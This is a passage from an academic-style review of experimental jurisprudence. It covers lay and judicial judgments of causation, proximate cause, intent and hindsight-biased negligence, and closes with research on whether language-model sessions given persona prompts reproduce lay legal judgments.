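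In the story of the pens, the problem arises only if both people take one, so the professor's act has a necessity of 1. His act is sufficient only if the assistant also takes a pen, so its sufficiency is the probability that people imagine her doing so. Suppose that people imagine a permitted act with probability 0.8 and a forbidden one with probability 0.2. If both people may take pens, each act has a strength of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.84. If the professor may not take one, the strength of his act rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96. The strength of the assistant's act falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36, because her act is sufficient only if he breaks the rule.

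The result is different when either event would be enough. In another story, Billy and Suzy both arrive at an office at 9 a.m. and set off a motion detector that needs only one person to trigger it. Billy's arrival has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because Suzy would have triggered the detector anyway. The causal strength of his arrival therefore equals the probability that people imagine him arriving. If his boss has told him to stay away, it falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

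| Event | Strength if both acts are allowed | Strength if the professor or Billy breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Professor takes a pen (both needed) | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Assistant takes a pen (both needed) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Billy arrives (either enough) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Suzy arrives (either enough) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The probabilities here are invented, so only the direction of each change matters. Earlier studies had already shown that breaking a rule makes someone seem more of a cause when both events are needed. The formula also implied that breaking a rule would make someone seem less of a cause when either event is enough. Icard and his colleagues tested this with the motion detector, and participants did see Billy as less of a cause when he had disobeyed his boss. A desire to blame Billy doesn't easily explain this result, since it should have made him seem more of a cause.

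The necessity part of the formula is the law's but-for test. The sufficiency part explains why people still count each of two fires as a cause when either alone would have burned down the house. But some parts of the formula have stronger support than others. Knobe and Shapiro expect it to need serious revision, and they note that Justin Sytsma found the reversal only when participants were not asked about both possible causes. Other researchers accept that wrongdoing affects causal judgments but attribute this to blame, or to a separate process from the one that makes rare events stand out.

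### Is proximate cause an ordinary concept?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about what judges do when they decide whether a cause is proximate. Formalists think judges identify an objective relation between an act and a harm, then use it to decide who is liable. Legal realists think judges first decide who should pay, then call that person's conduct the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro propose that a judge first considers whether the defendant's act was wrong or otherwise abnormal. That judgment affects whether she sees the act as the cause, which in turn affects whether she holds him liable. On this view, proximate cause is largely the ordinary concept of causation, and judgments about it are moral but don't follow from a prior decision about who should pay.

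One of their arguments against the realists concerns a drunk driver who runs over his wife in a state where spouses cannot sue each other for negligence. He does not have to pay, but no judge would deny that his driving caused her injuries. A realist can reply that judges use proximate cause as a disguise only in hard cases, and that this case is easy because the immunity rule settles it.

The account works best when a later wrongdoer intervenes. To turn degrees of causation into a yes or no, Knobe and Shapiro suggest that a later event supersedes the defendant's act if it is more abnormal than the act, but not if the two are about equally abnormal. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a boy of 13. The boy's mother tried to return it and, when the shopkeeper refused, hid it badly. Six months later, the boy found it, and a shot blinded a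 seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, he was still a proximate cause because the mother's carelessness was no worse than his illegal sale.

Two older groups of decisions provide a closer comparison. A city that left a dangerous hole beside a road was liable if someone carelessly forced a passer-by into it, but not if someone pushed the passer-by in deliberately. The hole and the fall are the same in both cases, but a deliberate push is a worse wrong than the city's careless maintenance. Similarly, a driver who injures someone is usually liable for further harm if a doctor then treats the victim carelessly, but not if a nurse attacks the victim in revenge for his bad manners.

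When someone negligently injures a person who later takes his own life while sane, courts have usually treated the suicide as a superseding cause. But they have allowed claims where the original wrong was deliberate, such as blackmail or rape. Knobe and Shapiro explain the difference by arguing that the law has traditionally regarded suicide as worse than negligence but not as bad as those crimes. Foreseeability alone does not explain the difference, but their explanation depends on a moral ranking that many people today would reject.

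### Does abnormality predict decisions better?

To avoid choosing convenient examples, Knobe and Shapiro took their cases from *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a standard textbook whose authors lean towards realism. But they judged for themselves how abnormal each event was, without independent raters, and they already knew how each case had ended. The cases therefore show that the account can fit many decisions, which is weaker evidence than predicting them correctly.

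The main rival to Knobe and Shapiro's account is the risk rule, a more precise version of the idea that defendants should pay for foreseeable harm. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In a 2021 review on Jotwell, Anthony Sebok points out that this rule already combines causation with a norm, so the choice was never just between formalism and realism. In his example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on someone's toe without being careless. Giving her the gun was wrong because she might shoot someone, and the broken toe did not result from that risk, so the risk rule explains why the adult is not liable for it. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, however, the adult should remain the proximate cause, because it is not abnormal for a child to drop something heavy.

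| What happened | Court's decision | Abnormality account | Risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning ignites residue that someone left in an oil tank | Liable | Fits only if the lightning's rarity does not count | Fits, since residue makes an explosion likely |
| A train conductor leaves a young woman half a mile from her station at night, and two men rape her | Liable | Needs an exception | Fits, since the conductor exposed her to attack |
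| A brakeman falls while repairing a defective coupling on a train | Not liable | Needs an exception | Fits, since the defect did not make a fall more likely |
| A person commits suicide while sane after a negligent injury, or after blackmail or rape | Usually not liable after negligence, but liable after some deliberate crimes | Fits, given a traditional ranking of the wrongs | Does not clearly explain the difference |
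| Someone deliberately pushes a passer-by into a hole that a city has left open | City not liable | Fits | Depends on how broadly one describes the risk |

The lightning case is awkward for Knobe and Shapiro's theory, which counts rare events as abnormal. If people imagine the careless cleaning with probability 0.2 and the lightning with probability 0.01, the formula gives the cleaning a strength of 0.80 and the lightning 0.99, so the lightning should supersede the cleaning. Knobe and Shapiro avoid this result by comparing only how morally wrong the two events are, but rarity was supposed to work the same way as wrongdoing.

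They acknowledge the problem with *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), the case of the young woman on the railway line, since rape is far more abnormal than forgetting to stop a train. They suggest that when a defendant had a duty to protect the victim from a later crime, the duty makes people think of that crime, so they do not treat it as superseding. This is plausible and testable, but they had no study to support it. For *Goneau v. Minneapolis* (1922), the case of the brakeman, they say that courts override the ordinary concept for policy reasons. Otherwise, the railroad would have to pay for any fall on the way to or from the coupling. But the risk rule gives the right answer in both cases without an exception.

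The two accounts differ most clearly when two fires merge and either alone would have caused the damage. Under the formula, a natural fire is more of a cause than one that a company started carelessly, just as Suzy is more of a cause than Billy. A realist would expect courts to hold the company liable, since only the company did something wrong. In *Cook v. Minneapolis* (1898), the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to hold a railroad liable when its negligent fire had joined another fire for which no one was known to be responsible. The ruling fits the formula well but is surprising on the realist view.

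But most American courts would allow the company to be held liable, and a later Wisconsin decision undermined *Cook*. Knobe and Shapiro reply that the natural fire is the stronger cause but doesn't weaken the company's fire, just as Suzy's arrival leaves Billy's at 0.2. Courts may disagree about whether a stronger cause supersedes a weaker one. But because this account fits both answers, neither is much evidence for it. Policy is a simpler explanation for the majority rule, since negligent companies would have less reason to be careful if they could escape liability whenever a natural fire arrived at the same time.

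The risk rule accounts for more kinds of cases than abnormality does, particularly when nobody else has done anything wrong. Abnormality is more helpful in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, where it explains distinctions that *Prosser and Keeton* found hard to put into words. Sebok accepts that abnormality does not give wrong answers there, but notes that such cases are becoming less important in American law, since courts can now often divide responsibility between several wrongdoers instead of asking whether one has replaced another.

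The cases about deliberate wrongdoers may also have simpler explanations. Hart and Honoré thought that a voluntary human act breaks the chain of causation. In three experiments, Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird (*Causes, Enablers and the Law*, 2019) found that people distinguish actions that bring about a wrongful outcome from actions that only make it possible. For example, someone who pushes a person into a hole brings about the fall, while the city that left the hole makes it possible. An experiment that varied a person's role and wrongdoing separately could show which of the two matters.

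Jiménez (2021) objects in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* that the content of a legal concept does not depend on how lay people understand it. Knobe and Shapiro partly avoid this objection by testing their account on judges' decisions. But judges and lay people could reach the same result in the air-rifle case without using the same concept, since a lawyer applying the risk rule would also reach that result.

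### Where lay people and the law disagree

Lay and legal judgments seem to agree about many standard cases of superseding causes, so the evidence that they differ is weaker here than for "results from" and "because of". They differ more sharply over wrongdoing unrelated to the harm. Under the risk rule, a defendant's misconduct counts only if the harm came from a danger that made the misconduct wrongful. Alicke's participants gave weight to the cocaine, even though it did not make John's driving more dangerous.

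Güver and Kneer tested this more directly in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*. They gave people stories in which someone breaks a rule that is irrelevant to the outcome, or simply silly, and participants still saw the rule-breaker as more of a cause. The normality account can explain this, because breaking even a silly rule is abnormal. But then the ordinary concept is a poor guide to liability. For example, a driver whose licence expired last week breaks a rule whenever she drives. If she crashes while driving carefully, American courts generally do not hold her liable just because her licence had expired, but a juror who relied on the ordinary concept might be tempted to.

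## Do lawyers judge differently, and which lay judgments are errors?

Professional judges, not lay juries, decide nearly all criminal trials in France. If legal training replaces the lay concept of intent with the legal one, mismatches between the two matter mainly in countries with juries. Otherwise, judges may make the same mistakes as jurors.

### French judges and the mayor

In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave both stories about Knobe's indifferent chairman to 36 French judges with an average of 17 years' experience. Of these judges, 86% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 11% said he had helped it intentionally. The gap was at least as large as among Knobe's lay participants. In a separate study of 59 French lawyers, the figures were 59% and 21%.

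Another 32 judges read about the mayor of a small beach town who approves a new road. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants traffic to flow. In one version, the construction disturbs some animals, but everything goes back to normal. In the other, the animals die and the damage lasts. The judges rated how much they agreed that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.33 for the milder version and 5.18 for the severe one.

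The mayor's case is harder to reconcile with the law than the chairman's. The law can treat foreseen harm as intended, as German criminal law sometimes does. But courts are supposed to assess a defendant's state of mind separately from the severity of the harm. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that if severity counted, whether someone broke a vase intentionally would depend partly on how much the vase was worth.

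With so few judges, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 3.1 points. The researchers also did not ask the judges to answer as if they were in court. A judge may use "intentionally" in its everyday sense in an online questionnaire and still apply the criminal code correctly at work.

### Did the mayor do any harm?

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some judges gave low ratings because they saw no harm in the milder version. They gave the mayor's story to 80 law students and 80 lay people in Germany. Lay people's average rating rose from 4.48 in the milder version to 6.00 in the severe one, while law students' average rose only from 4.20 to 4.95.

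The researchers then asked everyone who denied that the harm was intentional to explain why. Five law students, all of whom read the milder version, answered that no harm had occurred. Without these five, the law students' average for the milder version was 4.50, and the effect of severity was no longer significant.

This supports the suspicion only weakly. Only people who had given low ratings were asked the follow-up question, so leaving out the five was bound to raise the average. The remaining difference of 0.45 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.3, which is compatible both with no effect and with one almost as large as the effect among lay people.

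Prochownik and colleagues therefore wrote four new stories, each with two versions that both involved clear harm. In one story, a chief physician tests a new drug, and his patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. This time, 194 law students and 200 lay people imagined that they were judges deciding the cases. The severity of the harm did not significantly affect either group's judgments of intent.

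But participants rated the milder harms nearly as bad as the severe ones (law students' averages were 5.4 and 5.7 out of 7), so severity had little chance to affect their judgments of intent. The experiment also cannot show that legal training protects people from the effect, because it did not appear in lay participants either. It cannot show whether the instruction to imagine being a judge made a difference, because everyone received it.

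### Training, selection or the question?

Lawyers may judge intent differently because they have learned a legal concept of it. But people who already think differently may be more likely to study law, and lawyers may be more likely to treat a survey question as a legal one. A study of judges alone, like the French one, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Legal concepts and legal expertise* (Tobia, 2024) compared 774 people from four groups: lay people, law students, students of other subjects and American judges. The study varied the severity of the outcome and whether participants judged intent in an ordinary or a legal context.

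| Average rating of intent | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context | 4.48 | 3.69 |
| Legal context | 3.96 | 3.05 |
| Moderate outcome | 4.22 | 3.38 |
| Severe outcome | 4.19 | 3.26 |

Both groups were less willing to call an act intentional in the legal context, and severity barely affected either group's judgments. The effect of severity differed significantly among the four populations, so any effect must have come from people without legal training.

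The comparison with students of other subjects helps rule out youth or a university education as the explanation. Selection is harder to rule out because people who choose law may already be unusually careful about definitions. But even careful people would need to know that the law uses "intentionally" more narrowly before they could lower their ratings in a legal context. Legal training is therefore the more plausible explanation, though following the same students through law school would test it more directly.

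Tobia concludes that lay concepts are not equivalent to experts' legal concepts, and he warns against drawing conclusions about one from studies of the other. His experiment tested only intent. It means we cannot assume that judges share the lay concepts of consent and causation, but it does not show that their concepts differ.

The legal concept of intent also varies between branches of law. The Model Penal Code separates purpose from knowledge, while American tort law can treat a harm as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain. The Restatement limits this tort rule, so the owner of a planned high-rise who can predict that some workers will be seriously injured during construction does not injure them intentionally. Two well-trained lawyers could therefore disagree about the mayor because they have different branches in mind.

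Legal training doesn't remove every questionable influence either. Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* reports five experiments with 1,446 people, using cases in which company directors caused a harmful side effect. Participants thought that a director of bad moral character had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than one of good character. This influence affected both legal professionals and lay people. Severity had limited and inconsistent effects, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the results from the 32 French judges.

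Researchers have asked lawyers and lay people whether various acts break a rule such as "no vehicles in the park". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers give more weight than lay people to the text of a rule, as opposed to its purpose. Lay people also rely more on the text when researchers pay them to coordinate their answers, so lawyers may favour the text partly because their role requires them to reach the same answers as other lawyers.

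### Mistakes by whose standard?

A juror who takes "knowingly" to mean "probably aware" makes a mistake by the law's standard. Lewis argues in *Competing Conceptual Inferences and the Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence* that this standard is useful only if lawyers apply it consistently. In England and Wales, a person has the mental capacity to make a decision only if she can, among other things, "understand" the relevant information and "use or weigh" it. Scott Kim and colleagues examined 131 court cases from 2008 to 2018 and found eight interpretations of "understand", seven of which overlapped with interpretations of "use or weigh". If lay people interpreted "understand" in yet another way, it would be hard to say which expert interpretation they had got wrong.

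People can also make mistakes by their own standards. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for such mistakes using a story about Ms Russel's strawberry farm. They think a detail probably isn't part of a concept if it affects people's judgments of a single story but not their judgments when they compare stories side by side. They call this preliminary evidence, and note that a strong bias might persist even when people compare the stories.

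Of the 169 people who each read one ending, those who read about the flood gave different estimates of probability. They also thought Ms Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, was more negligent and deserved more blame and punishment. When another 84 people compared two farmers, only the difference in objective probability was no longer statistically significant. The differences in ratings of negligence, recklessness and the farmers' reasons were small, and those for blame and punishment were larger.

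Nearly four in five participants gave both farmers the same objective probability, to within 5 points out of 100, but only 49% thought they deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the outcome is part of the ordinary concept of deserved punishment, but not of probability, negligence or recklessness. They conclude more tentatively that it isn't part of the concept of blame either, since most people blamed both farmers equally but the averages still differed.

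By the same test, the French judges' answers about the chairman look like part of their concept of intent. Each judge read both stories, and 78% still answered them differently. No judge saw both versions of the mayor's story, so we don't know whether severity would still have affected their answers if they had compared the two. As another test, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde suggest asking judges what definition of intent they accept. If that definition conflicted with their answers, the answers would be mistaken by the judges' own standard.

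Even if severity is part of the lay concept, the law need not adopt it. Tobia treats whether the law should do so as an open question, but not whether racist attitudes should influence a verdict.

### Consistency and learning from a flood

Kneer and Skoczeń named both farmers in every question to encourage comparison, which made people more likely to match their answers just to look consistent. They also recruited through Mechanical Turk, whose users may be especially prone to guess what a researcher wants and answer accordingly.

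But a wish to look consistent doesn't easily explain why half of the participants gave the two farmers different punishments. In another experiment, with 321 people, each participant judged only one farmer, but some also read how her story could have ended otherwise. Those who did had no second answer to match, yet the outcome no longer significantly affected their judgments of probability or negligence.

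A more serious difficulty is that it can be reasonable to learn from an outcome. Suppose a reader thinks the river is equally likely to be one that floods in 5% of years or in 20%. Before she knows the ending, her best estimate of the chance of a flood that year is 12.5%. A flood is four times as likely on the second kind of river, so after reading about one, she should put the chance that the river is of that kind at 80%. Her estimate of the chance of a flood that year should then rise to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20%, or 17%. After a year without a flood, it should fall to about 12%.

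A single reader who learns that one of two identical farms flooded and the other stayed dry has the same evidence about both, so she should give them the same probability. A rational reader would therefore produce the pattern that Kneer and Skoczeń interpret as a sign of error. Their results for objective probability cannot show how much of the difference between the groups was a mistake.

This defence does not work when the question is whether Ms Russel had good reasons to expect a dry year. The flood could not change the reasons she had beforehand, and in the story nobody saw the downpour coming. Yet the outcome affected answers to this question even more than it affected estimates of objective probability. This is better evidence of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

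### Can a court correct for hindsight?

In negligence cases, courts ask what a reasonable person would have recognized at the time, so hindsight bias can make a defendant seem more careless than she was. Kneer and Skoczeń's statistical analysis suggests that the flood made people think Ms Russel had better reasons to expect it, which made her seem more negligent and so more blameworthy. But about two thirds of the flood's effect on punishment did not depend on judgments of probability or negligence. Kneer and Machery reported in 2019 that severe harm leads to harsher penalties both directly and by making people seem more negligent (cited in Kupfer 2026, *Mental states*).

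Participants gave all these answers after they had read the outcome, so the analysis alone cannot show which judgments caused which. A better test is to change the perceived probability and see whether judgments of negligence change too. Kneer and Skoczeń asked some participants to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome. Others read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%.

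The table shows the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Judgment | No correction | Estimated the risk first | Expert gave the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Farmer's reasons | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
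| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The expert's estimate helped much more than asking people to make their own. With it, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on judgments of negligence, though a small effect may have remained. But over half of the participants still gave an objective probability above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts would need to choose such experts carefully, because their estimates have so much influence.

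Hindsight could also change the result of the Hand formula. In the example of the chemical trucks, the company did not have to spend an extra $75,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. But if a juror learns of an accident and raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%, the expected loss doubles to $100,000. She would then find the company negligent even if she applied the formula correctly.

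The same bias may have affected Jaeger's participants, even though he told them the risks, as the expert witness did. Hindsight is less likely to explain the effect of common practice, because an injury occurred whether 10% or 90% of companies would have taken the precaution.

It is less clear whether outcomes belong to the lay concept of reasonableness. Kneer (2022) describes the concept as outcome-sensitive, but when people compared the two farmers, about 80% judged them equally negligent. If negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, this suggests that most people would not defend a difference in reasonableness either. However, Kneer and Skoczeń asked whether each farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is not quite the same as asking whether she acted reasonably.

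### How stable are the human findings?

In *Experimental Legal Philosophy*, Donelson calls an intuition reliable if the same case consistently produces it and irrelevant factors hardly change it. If most people supported a theory on Monday and most rejected it on Tuesday, neither majority would be strong evidence for or against the theory.

The usual estimate is that about 70% of findings in experimental philosophy replicate, meaning that a new study gets the same result. Experimental jurisprudence uses similar methods but often asks about different concepts, and it has no comparable estimate. The 70% figure is a reason for caution, but it isn't the probability that a particular finding about consent or causation will replicate.

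A result may also depend on the story. Kneer and Skoczeń repeated their five flood experiments with a story about a driver who speeds through a usually deserted intersection, and most results were similar. The outcome again affected judgments of negligence, although 90% of participants who compared the two endings judged the drivers equally negligent. But the outcome's effect on judgments of recklessness almost disappeared, falling from 0.33 to 0.05. Findings based on one story, such as the mayor's, therefore need testing with others.

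Careless answers are a known problem on the websites where researchers recruit participants. In the flood experiments, Kneer and Skoczeń excluded between 12% and 29% of their recruits, for reasons such as failing an attention check, misunderstanding the story or finishing in under two minutes. Such checks remove some bad data, but if people fail them more often after reading one ending than the other, the remaining groups are no longer fully random.

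The evidence from outside the United States is strongest for intent. Researchers have found the side-effect effect in several cultures and in children, and Kneer and colleagues have reported that severity affected judgments of intention and knowledge across 12 countries. Much of the evidence on the other concepts comes from the United States, where Sommers, Jaeger and Macleod all conducted their surveys, so their results may not describe how people elsewhere understand consent, negligence or causal language.

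A pattern found in many countries may not reflect a coherent concept. Donelson describes a study of 11 countries in which participants said that no law could violate certain principles, such as being public and intelligible, but also that actual laws do violate them. In the original American study, the two contradictory answers came from separate groups. Comparison again changed the result, since people who answered both questions tended to reject the principles.

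## Do language models follow lay patterns on negligence and consent?

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments, using language models in place of human participants: one by Jaeger on negligence, one by Sommers on lies and consent, and one by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers on a fee hidden in fine print. He wanted to know whether models could give judges, regulators and litigants a cheap estimate of what ordinary people consider reasonable.

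He later revised the article under the title *The Generative Reasonable Person*. The revision reports nearly 10,000 model judgments, and its main conclusion is still that models respond to the same features of a case as lay people do. But some of its results differ sharply from those of the 2025 version, which is a reason for caution about the method.

### Model sessions as participants

Arbel calls his method a silicon randomized controlled trial. Each "participant" is a separate session with a model, with no memory of the others. He randomly assigns each session one version of a story and compares the average answers across versions, as in a between-subjects experiment with people.

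He chose this design because a model asked what "reasonable" means may just repeat a textbook definition. A model shown two versions of a story in one session may also infer what the researcher is testing and adjust its answers, since developers train models to give users what they seem to want. Each session therefore includes only one version, so a model told that 90% of companies take a precaution has no hint that other sessions say 10%.

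The same model gives different answers in different sessions, partly because it chooses its words with some randomness. Most of the variety is meant to come from persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described individual. Arbel generated a population of these individuals to match US demographics. One is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat, belongs to a mainline Protestant church and has an IQ of 102. The prompt describes her as warm, practical and responsible, and instructs the model to simulate her knowledge, values and beliefs.

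In the 2025 negligence study, each of 12 models judged four cases as each of 117 personas, giving 5,616 answers, of which 5,595 were usable. Unlike a survey of a thousand people, a thousand sessions with one model measure a single model's answers. The measurement is precise, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, but it doesn't show how another model would answer.

The models could also write an explanation in free text before answering, while the human participants responded directly. Arbel allowed this because earlier research suggests that models reason better when they can write freely. He used another model to convert the text into numbers and checked random samples by hand.

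He first checks whether a model's answers show directional agreement with people's. If they do, he then checks calibration, his term for level agreement. His claim that models have learned how ordinary people judge reasonableness is based on the first check.

The models in the 2025 version included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their developers have since replaced them all with newer models. The revision used eight models, some proprietary and some open, but only seven in the negligence study.

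### Custom and cost in negligence

In Jaeger's first experiment, common practice (custom) affected people's negligence judgments much more than the cost of a precaution did. The table compares these effects with those for the models, in points on his 21-point scale.

| Detail of the story | People | Models, 2025 version | Models, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common, not rare | 4.98 | 2.6 in the closest model | 9.71 |
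| The precaution costs less than the expected loss, not more | 1.11 (not significant) | Small and not significant | 4.41 |

Custom mattered more than cost in both versions, as it did for people. Arbel finds this striking because he expected models to have learned the opposite from textbooks and case law.

The sizes of the effects are much less stable. In 2025 Arbel reported that every model responded to custom less than people did, but in the revision the models responded almost twice as strongly as people. The change in the set of models may explain part of the difference, and changes in prompts or scoring could explain more. Someone who relied on the 2025 version to correct a model's answers would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

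Arbel correctly replies that human effects also vary when a study is repeated. The effect of custom fell to about three points in Jaeger's second experiment. But effects of three to five points are still far from 9.71.

The gap between the models' scores for common and rare precautions was 4.73 points larger than the gap between people's, so the models' scores must have differed from people's by about 2.4 points or more in at least one of the two conditions. If the models' overall average was the same as people's, they would have scored about 7.9 when the precaution was rare, which leans towards the company. People averaged 10.27 in that condition, close to the middle of the scale.

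Cost also had a larger effect relative to custom in the models than in people. The effect of cost was about 45% of the effect of custom in the models, compared with about 22% in people. The models' cost effect of 4.41 points is also well above the confidence interval for people, which ends at about 2.6. Arbel suggests that models may have picked up ideas about efficiency from legal doctrine. However, in Jaeger's later and larger experiments, lay people did respond to cost when the cases were simple and in plain language. The models may therefore be closer to lay judgment than they appear from the 2021 figures, but testing this would require giving them the newer cases.

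Moreover, a model that had learned only doctrine would probably not ignore custom. Arbel himself cites *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), in which the Supreme Court accepted that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do. Training on thousands of such opinions could teach a model to raise its negligence score when a company ignored a common precaution. The large effect of custom is therefore evidence against a purely economic view of negligence, but it fits both the lay concept and the law.

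### Essential and material lies

To study consent, Arbel used Sommers's story about a man who buys a toy for charity to earn loyalty points. The material lie is about the points, and the essential lie is about what he is buying. People rated the lie about the points as more important to the buyer but less damaging to his consent.

In the revision, seven of the eight models reproduced this pattern. It is the most interesting of the three results because a general tendency to judge lying harshly would not easily produce it. A model that lowered its consent rating as a lie became more important would have rated consent lower after the lie about the points.

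The results in the 2025 version were much less favourable. Six of the nine models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, attributed less consent after the material lie than after the essential one, the opposite of the human result. Arbel presented the findings mainly through the best-performing models and acknowledged that this introduced a selection effect. Across the two versions, some models followed the lay pattern and others did not, and the details of the prompt may also have affected the results.

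Arbel seems wrong to argue that a model that knew only legal doctrine would be expected to predict the opposite of the human pattern. Where courts distinguish fraud in the factum from fraud in the inducement, it is the essential lie that defeats consent. Arbel's own footnotes cite the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which consent is ineffective if a misrepresentation concerns the essential character of the conduct. In contract law, either lie could let the buyer out of the sale, which would suggest no difference between the two versions. Neither body of law implies that the lie about the points leaves less consent.

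So the models could have matched the human pattern by following legal doctrine. A more informative experiment would use a case in which lay judgments and doctrine moved in opposite directions. Sommers's stories about essential lies would not suit this test well, because in them the lay concept roughly matches the law's distinction.

### A fee in the fine print

In the third experiment, a consumer learns that she has been paying a $2.99 charge on her debit payments. She was told, both orally and in writing, that there would be no fee, but the fine print authorizes it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 56 lay people recruited through Mechanical Turk and 55 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools how far she had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court would be to enforce it.

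The lay participants gave their highest ratings to enforceability, lower ratings to consent and their lowest to fairness. They expected courts to enforce a fee that they thought was unfair and that the consumer had not fully accepted. They rated both consent and enforceability higher than the legally trained group did. Arbel calls them contract formalists because they take a signed document to be more binding than it often is.

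All eight models in the revision put the three ratings in the same order. This is weak evidence of a lay concept, because a lawyer could easily give the same order. Courts often enforce terms that a customer never read, so a contracts teacher may rate a term as enforceable without thinking it fair or fully agreed to.

The ratings themselves are more useful here, because the lay and legally trained groups differed in how high their ratings were. Five of the eight models gave ratings closer to the lay group's, and three gave ratings closer to the legally trained group's. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would be closer to the lay group 36% of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence that models in general answer more like lay people than like legally trained people.

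In 2025 Arbel used a looser test, which counted a model as similar to lay people if its average answer was within one standard deviation of theirs. That range typically contains about two thirds of individual answers. It overlapped with the range for legally trained people, so a model could count as similar to both groups. Most of the 12 models were similar to lay people on enforceability and half were on fairness, but only about four were on consent.

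Arbel found that Mistral Medium, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro did consistently well, while other models did consistently badly. A judge who wanted to use a model would have to know in advance which ones to trust. Arbel accepts that there is currently no theory for identifying them, and that testing many models makes it more likely that some will match people by chance.

### What did personas change?

To measure the effect of the personas, Arbel repeated the 2025 negligence study without them. He divided the change in a model's score by the change in people's scores, and compared the result with and without personas:

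Alignment gain = (model's change ÷ people's change) with personas − (model's change ÷ people's change) without personas

For example, if people's scores rise by 5 points when a precaution is common, and a model's rise by 3 points with personas and 2 without, the model's rise is 0.6 of people's with personas and 0.4 without, a gain of 0.2. Arbel reports that personas improved alignment by 7.23% across the models (p < 0.001). Nearly all of this improvement came from a stronger response to custom, and the response to cost hardly changed.

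Under this formula, a larger effect scores higher even when it takes a model further from people. A model that matched people exactly would have a ratio of 1. With the revised figure of 9.71 points, the ratio for custom is about 1.95, so this exaggerated response would score as better aligned than a perfect match. The distance from 1 would be a better measure.

The 2025 figures also show that personas did not help every model. Without personas, the closest model responded to custom by 4.6 points, near the human figure of about 5. With personas, the closest model responded by only 2.6. In the hidden-fee study, personas mostly led models to judge the fee fairer. They tended to bring models closer to lay people on fairness and enforceability, but not on consent. Arbel, summarizing the revision, calls the overall benefit modest.

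Even when a persona prompt brings a model's average answer closer to people's, the model may not be answering as someone like Mary Alvarez would. Arbel cites research by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who found that models playing a member of a demographic group sometimes sound more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. He also cites work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggesting that many apparent matches with particular groups come from the prompt's wording and disappear when researchers control for it.

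A model can also match people's average answer without reflecting how much they disagree. Sommers's participants tended to answer near one end of the consent scale or the other, so a model that always answered near the middle could match their average while resembling hardly any of them. James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey answers could resemble the general population's overall but represent the spread of opinion poorly. The spread matters for juries because a jury divided between two firm views may behave quite differently from one whose members are all unsure.

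### Do models see consent where people see it?

In the story about the loyalty points, the models' ratings agreed with people's in direction but differed greatly in level. After the material lie, people gave an average consent rating of 4.72 on a seven-point scale, which leans towards the buyer having consented. The models in the revision averaged 2.42, which leans towards him not having consented.

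On the canonical view, both lies invalidate the buyer's consent, so someone who held that view strictly would give the lowest rating in both versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average is 1.42 points above the lowest rating and 2.30 points below the human average. The models' ratings therefore follow the same direction as lay people's, but their level is closer to the canonical view. This is an interpretation of the two published averages, because Arbel did not set out to compare the models with the canonical view.

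The models' consent ratings seem to have been squeezed towards the lower end of the scale, though he describes them as compressed towards the middle. An average of 2.42 is well below the middle, and most models gave even lower ratings after the essential lie. He describes their ratings of how much the lie mattered as clustered near the top.

One possible explanation is that the models were trained on a great deal of law, philosophy and bioethics, in which writers usually treat deception as incompatible with consent. Another is that developers later train models by rewarding safe and polite answers. Arbel thinks this later training may distort the numbers but not the direction of the results. A model trained to criticize deceivers might well answer both that a lie mattered enormously and that the person deceived did not consent. A third possibility is that models use rating scales differently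 from people.

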